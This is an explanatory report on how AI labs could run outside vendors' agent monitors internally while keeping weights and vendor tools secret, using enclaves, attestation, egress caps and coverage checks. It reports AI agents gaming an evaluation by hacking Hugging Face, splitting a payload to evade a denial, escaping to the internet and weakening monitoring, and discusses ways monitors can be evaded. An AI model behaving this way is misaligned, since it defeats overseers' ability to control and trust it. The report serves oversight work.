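# Running outside firms' monitoring software inside AI labs instead of sharing model weights

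## What it means to run an outside firm's monitor inside an AI lab

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models and use them internally, often before releasing them to customers. Agents do much of this internal work. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other programs, rather than only answering questions. An agent with access to a lab's code can do damage, so labs run monitors. A monitor is a program, usually built on a second language model, that reads what an AI system does and flags or blocks some of its actions.

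Outside firms and nonprofits also write monitors. These vendors could ask a lab for a copy of its model or a feed of what the model does, or they could send the lab their software to run. Business customers call this last option self-hosting, because they install and run the vendor's software on their own machines.

### Why labs guard their weights and outsiders want access

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the files that store them can run the model without the lab's safeguards, and the lab has no reliable way to take the copy back. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from the labs, to list the risks of giving outsiders access. Its seven categories include theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login credentials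 and access that lasts longer than it should. According to the paper, labs have responded by restricting access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

Outsiders want access largely because AI labs do so much out of public view. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems exist first inside the company that built them, and that some may never leave it. They worry most that a lab will unknowingly use a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to do AI research. In July 2026, it came to light that hundreds of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, as Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) recounts.

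Visits by human investigators help, but they are short. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from another organisation investigated the Hugging Face case. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details. The short visit is a reason for a vendor to leave monitoring software in place permanently, but the agents' errors are a reason not to trust that software's judgement too much.

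Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing. They want automated monitoring alongside periodic inspections, and they suggest that AI tools could analyse material too sensitive for the lab to share directly. A vendor's program running inside the lab applies the same idea, since it reads material that the vendor's staff are not allowed to see.

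### Three arrangements

A vendor that receives the weights can study the model in any way it likes, but it learns only how its own copy behaves in its own tests. It can't see what the lab's copies are doing at the time, so sharing weights suits evaluation much better than monitoring.

A lab can keep its model weights and send only its traffic, meaning the prompts, answers and commands that pass between people, agents and machines, to the vendor's servers. Many cloud products work this way. For example, the cloud version of Watcher, a monitor for coding agents from the nonprofit-turned-vendor Apollo Research, relies on the company's servers for grading and session history, according to Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve*. This arrangement is riskier for a frontier lab than for most customers because the lab's internal traffic can contain unreleased code, research plans and the output of unreleased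 models.

If the software goes to the lab, both weights and traffic can stay there. The vendor's property does the travelling.

| Arrangement | Weights | Traffic | Tool's code | Alerts | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights go to the vendor | Lab and vendor | Vendor has only what its own copy produces | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Traffic goes to the vendor's servers | Lab | Lab and vendor | Vendor, apart from a small client at the lab | Vendor first, then lab | Both: the lab can stop the feed, the vendor can stop the service |
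| Software goes to the lab | Lab | Lab | Vendor, with a working copy at the lab | Lab | Lab |

The arrangement in the bottom row solves the lab's security problem by giving the lab control of nearly everything. By default, the lab being monitored holds the alerts and can turn the monitor off, though contracts and some of the hardware described below can limit that control.

### What a vendor can supply, and where it attaches

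Besides monitors, vendors can supply classifiers and sandboxes. A classifier is a model that sorts each input or output into categories such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented one that anybody can download. It takes a written policy and a piece of text, classifies the text under the policy, and gives its reasoning. The operator can therefore change the rules without retraining the model. Because OpenAI gives the classifier's weights away, it has no secret to protect when the tool runs on someone else's machine, whereas a commercial vendor usually would.

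A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. It makes certain actions impossible without having to judge whether a command is harmful. Outside partners test models' hacking skills in sandboxes, but OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that model activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries in two partners' evaluations.

A monitor or classifier needs a place to attach, and there are four main ones.

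- **Text in and out.** The tool sees what people ask and what the model answers. This is the easiest point to reach.
- **Actions.** The tool sees each command that an agent proposes, and may be able to stop it.
- **Written reasoning.** Many models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Outsiders often get a summary at most. METR (2026) did receive the raw version for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, under a non-disclosure agreement and with OpenAI reviewing and approving the published post.
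- **Internal activity.** As a model processes text, its weights produce long lists of intermediate numbers, or activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found a signal in the activations that accompanies reward hacking (earning a training reward by cheating) and built probes to detect it.

OpenAI's own system combines several of these. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the first layer uses probes on the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript.

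The deeper a monitor attaches to a model, the more the lab has to expose. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where an evaluator sees only outputs, from grey-box access, which gives a partial view inside, and white-box access, which includes the weights. A monitor that reads only final answers needs black-box access, one that reads raw reasoning needs grey-box access, and one that reads all the activations needs white-box access. A program installed at the lab can have white-box access while the vendor's employees have none, which is probably the best argument for the arrangement. Probes complicate this because they have to be trained on the particular model they will monitor, so either the lab trains them with the vendor's code or the vendor's employees come in to do it.

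### One command, step by step

Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to speed up a slow training script. Partway through, the agent proposes a command that would loosen the permissions on a shared storage folder. If the lab runs a vendor's monitor on its own machines, roughly the following happens.

1. A hook, a short piece of the vendor's code inside the agent's software, intercepts the command before it runs.
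2. The hook passes the command to the monitor, on a server that the lab operates, together with the recent history of the session. The history matters. IT Brief UK reports a case at OpenAI in which an agent, after an "Access is denied" error, split a payload into small steps so that no single step looked wrong.
3. The monitor combines all this with written rules on what counts as dangerous and sends it to a grading model, which returns a risk score. If the lab hosts the grading model too, nothing has left the building.
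4. The monitor compares the score with a threshold that the lab has set. A low score lets the command through. A high one blocks it or puts the question to the researcher.
5. The blocked command appears as an alert on the lab's dashboard. A member of the lab's staff opens the transcript and decides whether it was a real problem or a false alarm.

The vendor takes no part in any of the five steps. It wrote the hook, the monitor and perhaps the rules, and it may send updates. But it does not learn that the command existed, whether the reviewer agreed with the score, or whether someone raised the threshold because there were too many alerts.

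In offline monitoring, a model reads transcripts of an agent's work after the agent has acted, and people review what the model flags. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes this as the way labs address risks from their internal agents. The review can begin soon after the action. Business Today reported that in September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration to reach the live internet; the company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Researchers don't have to wait for offline review, but a command that has already run may be hard to undo.

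### What can pass between lab and vendor

Ordinary installed software often sends its maker telemetry, which is data about usage, errors or performance. A lab may refuse this or allow it under an egress limit, which caps how much information may leave a protected environment. For instance, the vendor might receive a daily count of alerts but no transcripts.

A vendor's monitor could also run on the lab's own computers inside a secure enclave, where the lab's engineers could not inspect it. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code was loaded into the enclave, so the vendor can check remotely that the lab started the agreed version.

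An attestation would not show that the lab's agents send their commands through the enclave. The share of relevant AI activity that passes through the monitor is called coverage. OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic remained outside its own monitor in March 2026, mainly in custom or local setups, IT Brief UK reported. By October the company was also monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which models train by trial and reward.

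A monitor with high coverage can still miss many harmful actions if its recall, the share of truly harmful cases that it flags, is low. With 99.9% coverage and 80% recall, about 80 in every 100 harmful actions would trigger an alert, assuming harmful actions are no more common in unmonitored activity than elsewhere. Recall is hard to establish in live use because nobody has a list of the cases the monitor missed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure the misses on open-ended real traffic. The false positive rate, the share of harmless cases flagged by mistake, affects how many false alarms someone has to read. At a million harmless actions a day, a rate of 0.1% means a thousand false alarms a day.

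OpenAI could at least look for these numbers in its own logs, but a vendor whose tool runs at a lab would have to ask the lab for them.

### What the public record covers

Public evidence on this arrangement comes mostly from two related fields, enterprise software and model evaluation. Enterprise software vendors document how ordinary companies install and run their monitors. In evaluation pilots, including a double-blind one with Google's Gemini, outsiders test a model rather than monitor it in use.

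As of early December 2026, there is no known public confirmation that any frontier lab runs an outside vendor's monitor on its internal agent traffic. Some labs may do so without disclosing it, since they have security reasons to keep their defences private.

The closest example is the agreement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the part saying that Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the Goodfire platform to analyse model internals, mainly for monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. A frontier lab has therefore publicly agreed to let a vendor's monitoring tool be used on its models. But the stated target is training runs, not the everyday traffic of internal agents, and Goodfire's staff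 will be present, unlike the vendor in the arrangement described above. Mother Jones found the terms of Goodfire's access the vaguest of the four.

Two other cases involve Apollo Research and an AI lab but don't show the lab running an outside firm's monitor. Apollo Research's product page, *Hand more work to AI agents, securely*, includes praise from an OpenAI co-founder for Apollo's research on scheming, but he does not mention using Watcher. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* lists a July 2026 pilot with Anthropic, in which Apollo tested a monitor that Anthropic had built.

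For the arrangement itself, then, most of the evidence is indirect. It bears on four questions:

1. **Integration cost.** How much engineering does it take to attach a vendor's tool to a lab's agents, and to keep it attached while both keep changing?
2. **Vendor IP.** With the tool's code, prompts and perhaps its own weights on the lab's machines, what stops the lab from copying them, or the lab's agents from reading them and working around the monitor?
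3. **Verification.** How can the vendor, or anyone else outside, know that the lab is running the agreed version on all the traffic it promised to cover?
4. **Lost insight.** How much does a monitor suffer when its maker no longer sees the alerts, the false alarms and the misses?

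## Designs that keep both the vendor's tool and the lab's model secret

### What the vendor has to lose

Much of a monitor's value can lie in the prompt that tells the grading model what to look for and the rubric for scoring it, which together may fill only a few pages. A vendor may also have trained its own classifier, whose weights need protecting too. The threshold for raising an alert is a single number, but an agent that knows it can tell how much it can get away with. Most vendors will also want a private test set of harmful and harmless transcripts to measure how well the monitor works. If the test set leaks into a lab's training data, the lab's models may learn to behave well on those cases, making the vendor's measurements largely uninformative.

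Vendors commonly ship self-hosted software as a container, a package that holds a program together with the libraries it needs. A container separates programs from one another but hides nothing from the machine's owner, so the lab's administrators can open it and read the prompt. Encrypting the files on disk doesn't help much, because the program has to decrypt them into memory, which the operating system controls. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, is no better by default. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the software that runs virtual machines normally manages their memory and can therefore read it. In either case, only the licence and the contract stop a lab from copying the tool.

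A contract may be enough for many vendors. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say on Google DeepMind's behalf that contracts and "zero-logging" (not recording what an outsider sends) have long kept outside evaluators' test prompts confidential. But in the project's technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn that even with these measures, test data could enter later training by accident. They cite a study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models. That doesn't show that anyone broke a contract, since benchmarks can leak in many ways. A monitor vendor's prompt could also enter training data by accident if the lab logs what its agents read and later trains on the logs.

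Secure enclaves can protect a model's weights and architecture, as well as users' data, by technical means rather than by promise alone. Anthropic has published design principles for running models in them. A lab could use an enclave to protect its own model on a cloud company's machines, and a vendor could use one to protect a classifier on the lab's machines. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, though it can make attacks by the machine's operator harder.

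An enclave can't stop the lab from imitating the monitor, however. The monitor is useless unless it tells the lab which actions it flags, and every action paired with its label is a training example. A lab that monitors a million actions a day collects a million examples a day through normal use. It could train its own classifier on them and cancel the contract. The vendor can forbid this in the licence and try to improve the monitor faster than the lab can copy it.

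### The case for mutual privacy

The lab has secrets as well, and the two sets of secrets get in each other's way. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M what it requires from the evaluator. Let P_E and R_E be the same for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

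P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

that is, when each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

The first overlap includes activations, training data and details of the architecture, which evaluators can use and labs guard. The second includes the evaluator's test questions. A lab has no direct need to read them, but it does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the simplest way to get this is to watch the evaluator work, which reveals the questions. Bucknall and his co-authors compare the danger of a lab seeing the questions to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised the official test and changed how the engine's emission controls worked. An AI lab wouldn't need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place.

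They conclude that privacy for both sides is essential and that current practice mostly protects the lab. Evaluators usually query a model through the lab's own servers and have to trust the lab not to log their questions. They also have little bargaining power, because a lab that dislikes their terms can refuse to work with them.

Bucknall and his co-authors consider two objections. The first is that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluations. They reply that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, and that only the more sensitive tests need to stay secret. The second is that collaboration produces better tests. After an audit by the organisation now called METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the method. Bucknall and his co-authors reply that labs could give evaluators more information instead, and that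 independence may be worth having evaluators rediscover some of what the lab already knows.

The collaboration objection is stronger for a monitor than for an evaluation, because a lab's staff have to work with a monitor every day, whereas an evaluation ends. When the monitor blocks a harmless command, staff need to know which rule it applied, or they can't tell whether the rule is badly written or the researcher did something odd. The lab also sets the threshold, so the threshold can't be secret from everyone there. The strongest candidates for strict secrecy are the classifier's weights, since the lab can run the classifier without seeing them, and the vendor's test set, which the lab never needs. The rubric is an intermediate case, because hiding it from the lab's agents matters more than hiding it from the few people who review alerts.

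Monitoring can therefore work without mutual privacy, as it does with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which keeps nothing hidden. Mutual privacy is better understood as a condition for getting vendors to take part when their business or test results depend on secrecy.

### The auditor in a box

An old solution to this kind of problem is a third party that both sides trust. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, describes one version in which that party hosts the model and the test, and another in which both are sent in encrypted form to an enclave. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, suggests that a capable AI model could be the third party.

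A design called auditor-in-a-box turns this into a protocol. It puts an open-weight language model inside an enclave, where it answers agreed questions about private data. Suppose a vendor wants to learn each week whether any of a lab's agents switched off a security log without permission. The protocol would run like this:

1. The vendor and the lab write a plan that fixes the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Some steps are Python code, which both sides sign word for word. Others are questions to a named open model, with rules that the questions must satisfy. The two sides negotiate the plan much as they would a contract, and both sign it.
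2. The enclave generates a pair of encryption keys. It publishes one of them along with an attestation, and the other never leaves in readable form. The lab uses the public key to encrypt its agents' logs, which only the enclave can then decrypt.
3. The enclave decrypts the logs, checks that the question falls within the signed plan, and runs the steps. It rejects any question outside the plan.
4. Ordinary code reduces the answer to the agreed format, in this case yes or no. Even if someone has tricked the language model into revealing a secret, the code lets only one bit through.
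5. If the answer is a mistaken yes, the lab can appeal within a set time. It can submit a small correction to the data that makes the flag disappear, or a second question whose answer explains the first. For instance, the "security log" may have been a dummy file in a test environment. The enclave evaluates the appeal under prompts that both sides have signed, so the lab doesn't have to show the vendor the file.

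A dishonest lab could keep submitting slightly different corrections until one of them removed a justified flag. To discourage this, the enclave records appeals, including failed ones, in a public ledger that nobody can edit afterwards. A lab that did this would have many rejected appeals on record, instead of the few quick corrections expected from an honest lab.

The designers argue that easy appeals allow a more sensitive monitor, because a false alarm then does little harm. This seems right for a weekly question but doubtful for a monitor that checks every command. A thousand false alarms a day could mean a thousand appeals, and somebody at the lab would have to find evidence for each one.

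A public prototype runs example plans from start to finish in a real enclave. In one of them, a user uploads chat messages and an AI company may learn only what share of the conversations concern work. The designers list what is still missing:

- Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, so neither the data nor the execution of plans is actually secure.
- Plans and data may disappear if the enclave restarts.
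- The interface isn't ready for real users, and the tools for negotiating a plan are only partly developed.
- Nobody who wants to break the guarantees has tried to do so as a party to a plan.

The prototype shows that the steps fit together, but no lab or vendor could trust it with a secret yet.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a similar system and tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. An AI auditor in an enclave answered questions such as whether the code implemented the system its paper described. When Rowstron deliberately gave it the wrong code, it detected the mismatch. But the strongest models did not fit in the enclave, so one mode of the system sends material to an outside AI provider, which must also be trusted. A lab would be unlikely to accept this for its internal logs unless the provider's model also ran in an enclave.

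### Running code that the other side can't read

The basic auditor-in-a-box protocol protects the lab's data better than it protects the vendor's tool. Both sides read and sign the prompts, so the lab gets a copy of the rubric. Because the model is open, the lab can also run an identical copy and practise against it. With enough attempts, the lab could find a prompt injection, a piece of text hidden in the data that makes the model ignore its instructions.

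The designers suggest two defences. The plan can authorise several models and let the enclave choose one at random, so that an attacker has to fool all of them. Each side can also put its own private filter in front of the model to detect injections. The other side can't inspect the filter, but this matters little because it knows the filter can only read the data and return a small amount of information, and can't change the logs or send them anywhere.

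A vendor could run a whole classifier this way. The classifier would read each action and return one label to the lab, which would never see the classifier's weights. This goes further than the designers' own use for the filters. The drawback is that the lab would be acting on labels from code it can't check for mistakes.

Trask and colleagues instead have each party submit its program with the secret parts blacked out. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as the addition of two arrays of numbers, and that none of these functions can send data over a network. This keeps data inside the enclave because even a secret program consists of elementary operations that are not secret. Both parties must approve the code before it runs.

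In the main test of mutual privacy so far, the team used the framework to run Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and evaluated the answers. The hidden-code rule was the weak point, because Gemini relied on proprietary functions and rewriting it to use only open ones would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore could not inspect or allow-list all the code. The team told AVERI, which accepted the setup and so had to take part of the software on trust.

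A monitor might be an easier case, because it is smaller than a frontier model's serving code and its vendor could build it from open functions from the start. Updates would be harder, because if both parties have to approve every version, a vendor that revises its rubric weekly needs weekly approval. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now hold back double-blind evaluation more than the computing cost does, and a monitor would need repeated code review.

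The lab may also worry that a hidden rubric will change without notice. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a remedy for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. An enclave signs a record that links the application, the result and a fingerprint of the model and rubric, which changes whenever either does. A lab could use such records to check that the monitor applied the same hidden rubric each time, but not to judge whether the rubric was any good. Gloria Z leaves open how much can stay secret. Keeping a model's numbers private may do little harm to an audit, but judging whether software is correct may be too difficult when part of it is hidden.

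### Reading internal activity without seeing the weights

Filters and allow-lists are enough for a monitor that reads text, but a probe needs the model's activations, which are among the things labs most want to protect. But Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals because a model may recognise that it is being tested without writing this in its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text would also miss this.

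Labs have good reasons to refuse. Bucknall and his co-authors note that activations might help someone reconstruct a model, and that its next-word probabilities can reveal one of its internal dimensions. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post from the enclave company Tinfoil, that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive.

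*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a way to give outsiders some of this access. The model runs in an enclave, and outside software interacts with it through an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard layer that exposes analytical signals from inside the model but not its raw parameters. A controlled exit limits how much of the result can leave the enclave. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each requiring the parties to trust different people, in the hope that more labs will accept at least one.

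A related architecture from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, gives an idea of what the signals could be. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four:

- Activation capture copies the intermediate numbers while the model runs.
- Representation steering changes those numbers to see how the model's behaviour changes.
- Expert-routing analysis records which of the model's specialised parts process a piece of text.
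- Input gradients measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

A monitor would mainly need to capture activations. Steering changes what the model does, so a lab would probably not allow it during real work. If the interface allowed only capture, it could pass the activations from an agreed layer to the vendor's probe inside the enclave. The probe would return a score, and the activations would stay in the enclave.

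Without a standard interface, the vendor would have to write new code for each lab's software, and its engineers would learn a lot about the model's architecture while doing it. Even with one, the vendor's training code would still have to run inside the enclave whenever the lab changed its model.

This layer is still a plan. The ICML paper describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production but says the interface still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain has shown that an existing tool for reading activations can run in enclaves on a model with about 744 billion parameters, with a 33–38% loss of speed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist.

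### How much can leak through a capped channel

Any tool that reports back to its vendor could leak secrets in its reports. An egress limit caps how much data the tool can send out, and so how much it could leak. For example, a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 8 trillion bits of weights. At a limit of one bit a week, even a tool that used every bit to steal weights would need about 154 billion years to send them all.

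Rowstron calculates that if an outsider may ask K questions, each with A possible answers, at most K × log₂(A) bits can leave through the answers. His system allows about 40 questions per session and four answers (true, false, unsure and error), so the limit is about 40 × 2 = 80 bits a session. The table compares this with a much looser cap of 1 megabyte, or 8 million bits, a day.

| Limit | Bits per year | Time to send 8 trillion bits |
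|---|---|---|
| One bit a week | 52 | 154 billion years |
| One 80-bit session a day | 29,200 | 274 million years |
| 1 megabyte a day | 2.9 billion | 2,700 years |

Even the loosest of these limits protects the full weights. A vendor could receive a fairly detailed daily report with no realistic chance of obtaining the model, as long as the cap holds and data cannot leave by any other route.

Smaller secrets are much less safe. A megabyte holds more than 150,000 words of English, plenty for an unreleased research plan or the code for a new training method. A simple probe that reads 10,000 activations consists of about 10,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, they would use only 2% of the daily megabyte, but would take about 3,000 years to send at one bit a week. Letting the vendor take trained probes out of the lab therefore allows a different kind of leak from letting out only counts of alerts.

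Secrets can leak even under very tight limits. Rowstron points out that someone can use yes/no questions to extract a secret one bit at a time. A 256-bit encryption key would take 256 questions. If each session allows 40, seven sessions are enough, so the lab also has to limit the total across sessions.

A single bit can also be sensitive in itself. A yes-or-no answer to "Did the lab's newest model try to disable its monitoring this week?" could move markets or start an investigation, and so might an answer about whether a major training run has failed. Limiting how many bits leave the lab doesn't remove this risk, so the lab has to judge what each question could reveal before it signs the plan.

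Timing can also carry information. If a tool may send its weekly bit at any second of the week, the choice among 604,800 seconds can convey about 19 more bits. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes. That would be fine for an audit but far too slow for a monitor that must decide whether a command may run. Such a monitor could answer the lab immediately and send its reports to the vendor on a fixed schedule.

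Written explanations need another kind of protection. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, show that a model in an enclave can still reveal private inputs in its answers, word for word or in paraphrase. They train the model to resist requests for the exact text of its inputs and add a second component that rewrites answers containing sensitive information. A vendor that wants to know why its monitor flagged something would need a similar filter, and the lab would have to trust that filter to identify what is sensitive.

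### What cryptography would cost

Enclaves require both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer, but cryptography could avoid this. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. In the standard example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. In principle, a vendor could supply the classifier's weights and the lab could supply the transcript, and they could run the monitor together without either seeing the other's input.

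Cryptographic methods are far too slow in practice for language models. Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 100-token explanation would take about five and a half hours. Even one-token verdicts on a million actions a day would require more than 2,300 such systems running around the clock. By comparison, McCann-Sayles and Verma say enclaves typically slow ordinary use of a model by 5–7%.

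A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could establish that a particular model produced a verdict. Gloria Z says this slows the model by several orders of magnitude. Cryptography may be more practical for a simple probe, which only multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results, though the lab would still have to run the calculation very often.

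Another way to avoid relying on the chipmaker is to check the computation physically. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which devices tap the network and a separate environment produces a report in an agreed format. Neither side has to trust any digital component, because the system repeats computations, compares the results and keeps the equipment under physical watch. This might suit rival governments, but for a vendor selling a monitor to a lab, it would probably cost more than the secrets are worth.

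## Proving that the agreed tool ran, and ran on everything

Suppose a lab promises to run a vendor's monitor on all its internal agents. To find out whether the lab has kept its promise, the vendor has to check three claims:

1. The lab loaded the right code.
2. The lab configured it as agreed.
3. All the relevant activity passed through it.

A monitor can be useless even if one or two of these conditions are met. The lab could run a genuine copy with the alert threshold so high that no action reaches it, or attach a well-configured copy to only one agent in ten. This can happen without bad intent, for example if someone raises the threshold during a week of false alarms and forgets to lower it again.

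### The attestation chain

An attestation from a secure enclave is good evidence that the lab loaded the right code. It depends on a chain of five links.

1. The vendor packs the monitor, its libraries and a small operating system into one file, called an image. It publishes the image or shows it to a reviewer whom both sides trust.
2. The vendor computes the image's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the image. It publishes the hash, ideally in a log that nobody can edit unnoticed.
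3. When the lab starts the enclave, the hardware computes its own hashes of the firmware and the image as they load. These hashes are the measurement.
4. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key that should never leave the chip. A certificate from the chip's maker shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The vendor checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with the hash it published.

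If the lab had altered the image, the measurement would not match the published hash. A matching measurement made up by the lab would have no valid signature.

The chain also lets the vendor hand over its secrets safely. As in the auditor-in-a-box, the enclave can publish an encryption key along with its attestation. A monitor vendor could ship a public image containing no secrets, then send the rubric and the classifier's weights, encrypted with that key, after the enclave passed the check. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to load secret models and test data. Its enclave also signs the result together with hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data, so nobody can later attach the result to a different model.

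Small mistakes can make attestations unreliable. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclaves in which WhatsApp runs AI features, such as summaries of private messages, before Meta launched them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. For example, the attestations did not show when the enclave had produced them, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave once could have reused its attestation indefinitely. Meta fixed this by including a random number from each new connection in each attestation. A monitor vendor needs the same protection, because otherwise a lab could switch the monitor off and keep presenting an old attestation.

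The WhatsApp system also accepted the firmware's own report of its security updates without checking it against the chipmaker's certificate. Meta fixed that too. Letting outsiders rebuild the image from its source code is harder. If they can't rebuild it, a reviewer who has read the source doesn't know whether the image came from it. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

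### Settings that the measurement misses

Another WhatsApp finding is relevant to whether a lab has configured a monitor as agreed. The system loaded some of its settings after the hardware had taken the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to change what the software did without invalidating the attestation. Meta now restricts what these settings may contain. Trail of Bits recommends that developers either measure everything an enclave loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

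A monitor's important settings include the threshold, the rubric, the types of command it inspects, how much of the session it reads, and whether a high score blocks a command or only records it. It would probably be easier to keep these settings in a separate file and include that file's hash in the attestation than for the vendor to build them into the image, because every change to the image would produce a new hash for the vendor to approve. Intel's attestations have a 64-byte field that the software inside the enclave can fill, with room for a 32-byte hash of the settings and a 32-byte random number from the vendor. The two sides could agree on a few permitted versions of the file, and the vendor would notice if the lab used any other.

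WhatsApp's system already does something similar for prompts. NCC Group (2025), another security firm that assessed the system, reports that the internet company Cloudflare keeps public logs of the enclave images and of hashes of the language model's prompts. A vendor could do the same for a monitor's rubric.

Settings that change while the monitor is running need a different kind of record. Intel's enclaves have registers for this, and software can add entries to them but can't remove any. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that AMD's comparable enclaves measure only what is present at launch. On AMD hardware, the monitor would have to keep its own log of changes, or the lab would have to restart it whenever a setting changed.

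With careful design, then, attestation can show that the lab loaded the right code and configured it as agreed. Coverage needs other evidence.

### Proving that nothing ran elsewhere

The auditor-in-a-box proposal distinguishes proof that something is happening (a positive commitment) from proof that nothing else is (a negative commitment). Proving that a monitor is reading commands is positive, and proving that no agents are working unmonitored is negative. Attestation provides only the positive kind, so a lab with a thousand agents could connect only ten of them to the monitor and still produce genuine attestations.

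Counting the commands the tool checked doesn't prove that it checked every command. The enclave could report that it checked 800,000 commands yesterday, but the vendor would also need the total number of commands, which only the lab has.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) face the same problem in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which considers how governments could check on one another's AI projects. They write that monitoring everything a deployed model does is difficult because it requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. Only the machines in the building could then run the model, so an inspector could list them and trace where their output goes. This works only if the weights have never left the building. Brundage and colleagues give the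 example of someone carrying them out on a USB stick, which would be hard to detect and could have large consequences.

Verifying a negative commitment therefore requires someone who has seen the whole system. That person must know which machines hold the weights, which programs can call the model and which credentials the agents use, and must be free to inspect anything that looks odd. Under the auditor-in-a-box proposal, an outside evaluator would work inside the lab with access to its data and part of its code. The evaluator would decide what to check and set up automated checks that keep running after the visit. There is some precedent for this, as a METR researcher has already been embedded at Anthropic to look for weaknesses.

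The evaluator also has to make repeat visits. A check that covered every agent in March may miss half of them by June because a team built a new tool and forgot to add the hook. Agents can also create gaps, as some did at OpenAI when they took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own monitoring. On each visit, the evaluator confirms that the old checks are still connected to the systems in use and looks for new things to check.

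Between visits, receipts could help show that the monitor ran. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, each of the model's answers can carry an attestation that links it to the model, the prompt and the audit result. A monitor could issue a similar receipt for every command it has checked, and the lab's code repository could reject any change that arrives without one. The evaluator would then have to inspect that one rule rather than every agent. But this would protect only the repository, and an agent can also do damage by deleting files or sending data out.

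### What a coverage gap costs

Suppose a monitor has 93% recall and sees 80% of agent activity. If harmful actions are spread evenly over all activity, it catches

0.93 × 0.80 = 0.744,

or about 74% of them. In this example, coverage costs more than recall does. Even a perfect monitor would catch only 80%, while the same imperfect monitor with 95% coverage would catch about 88%.

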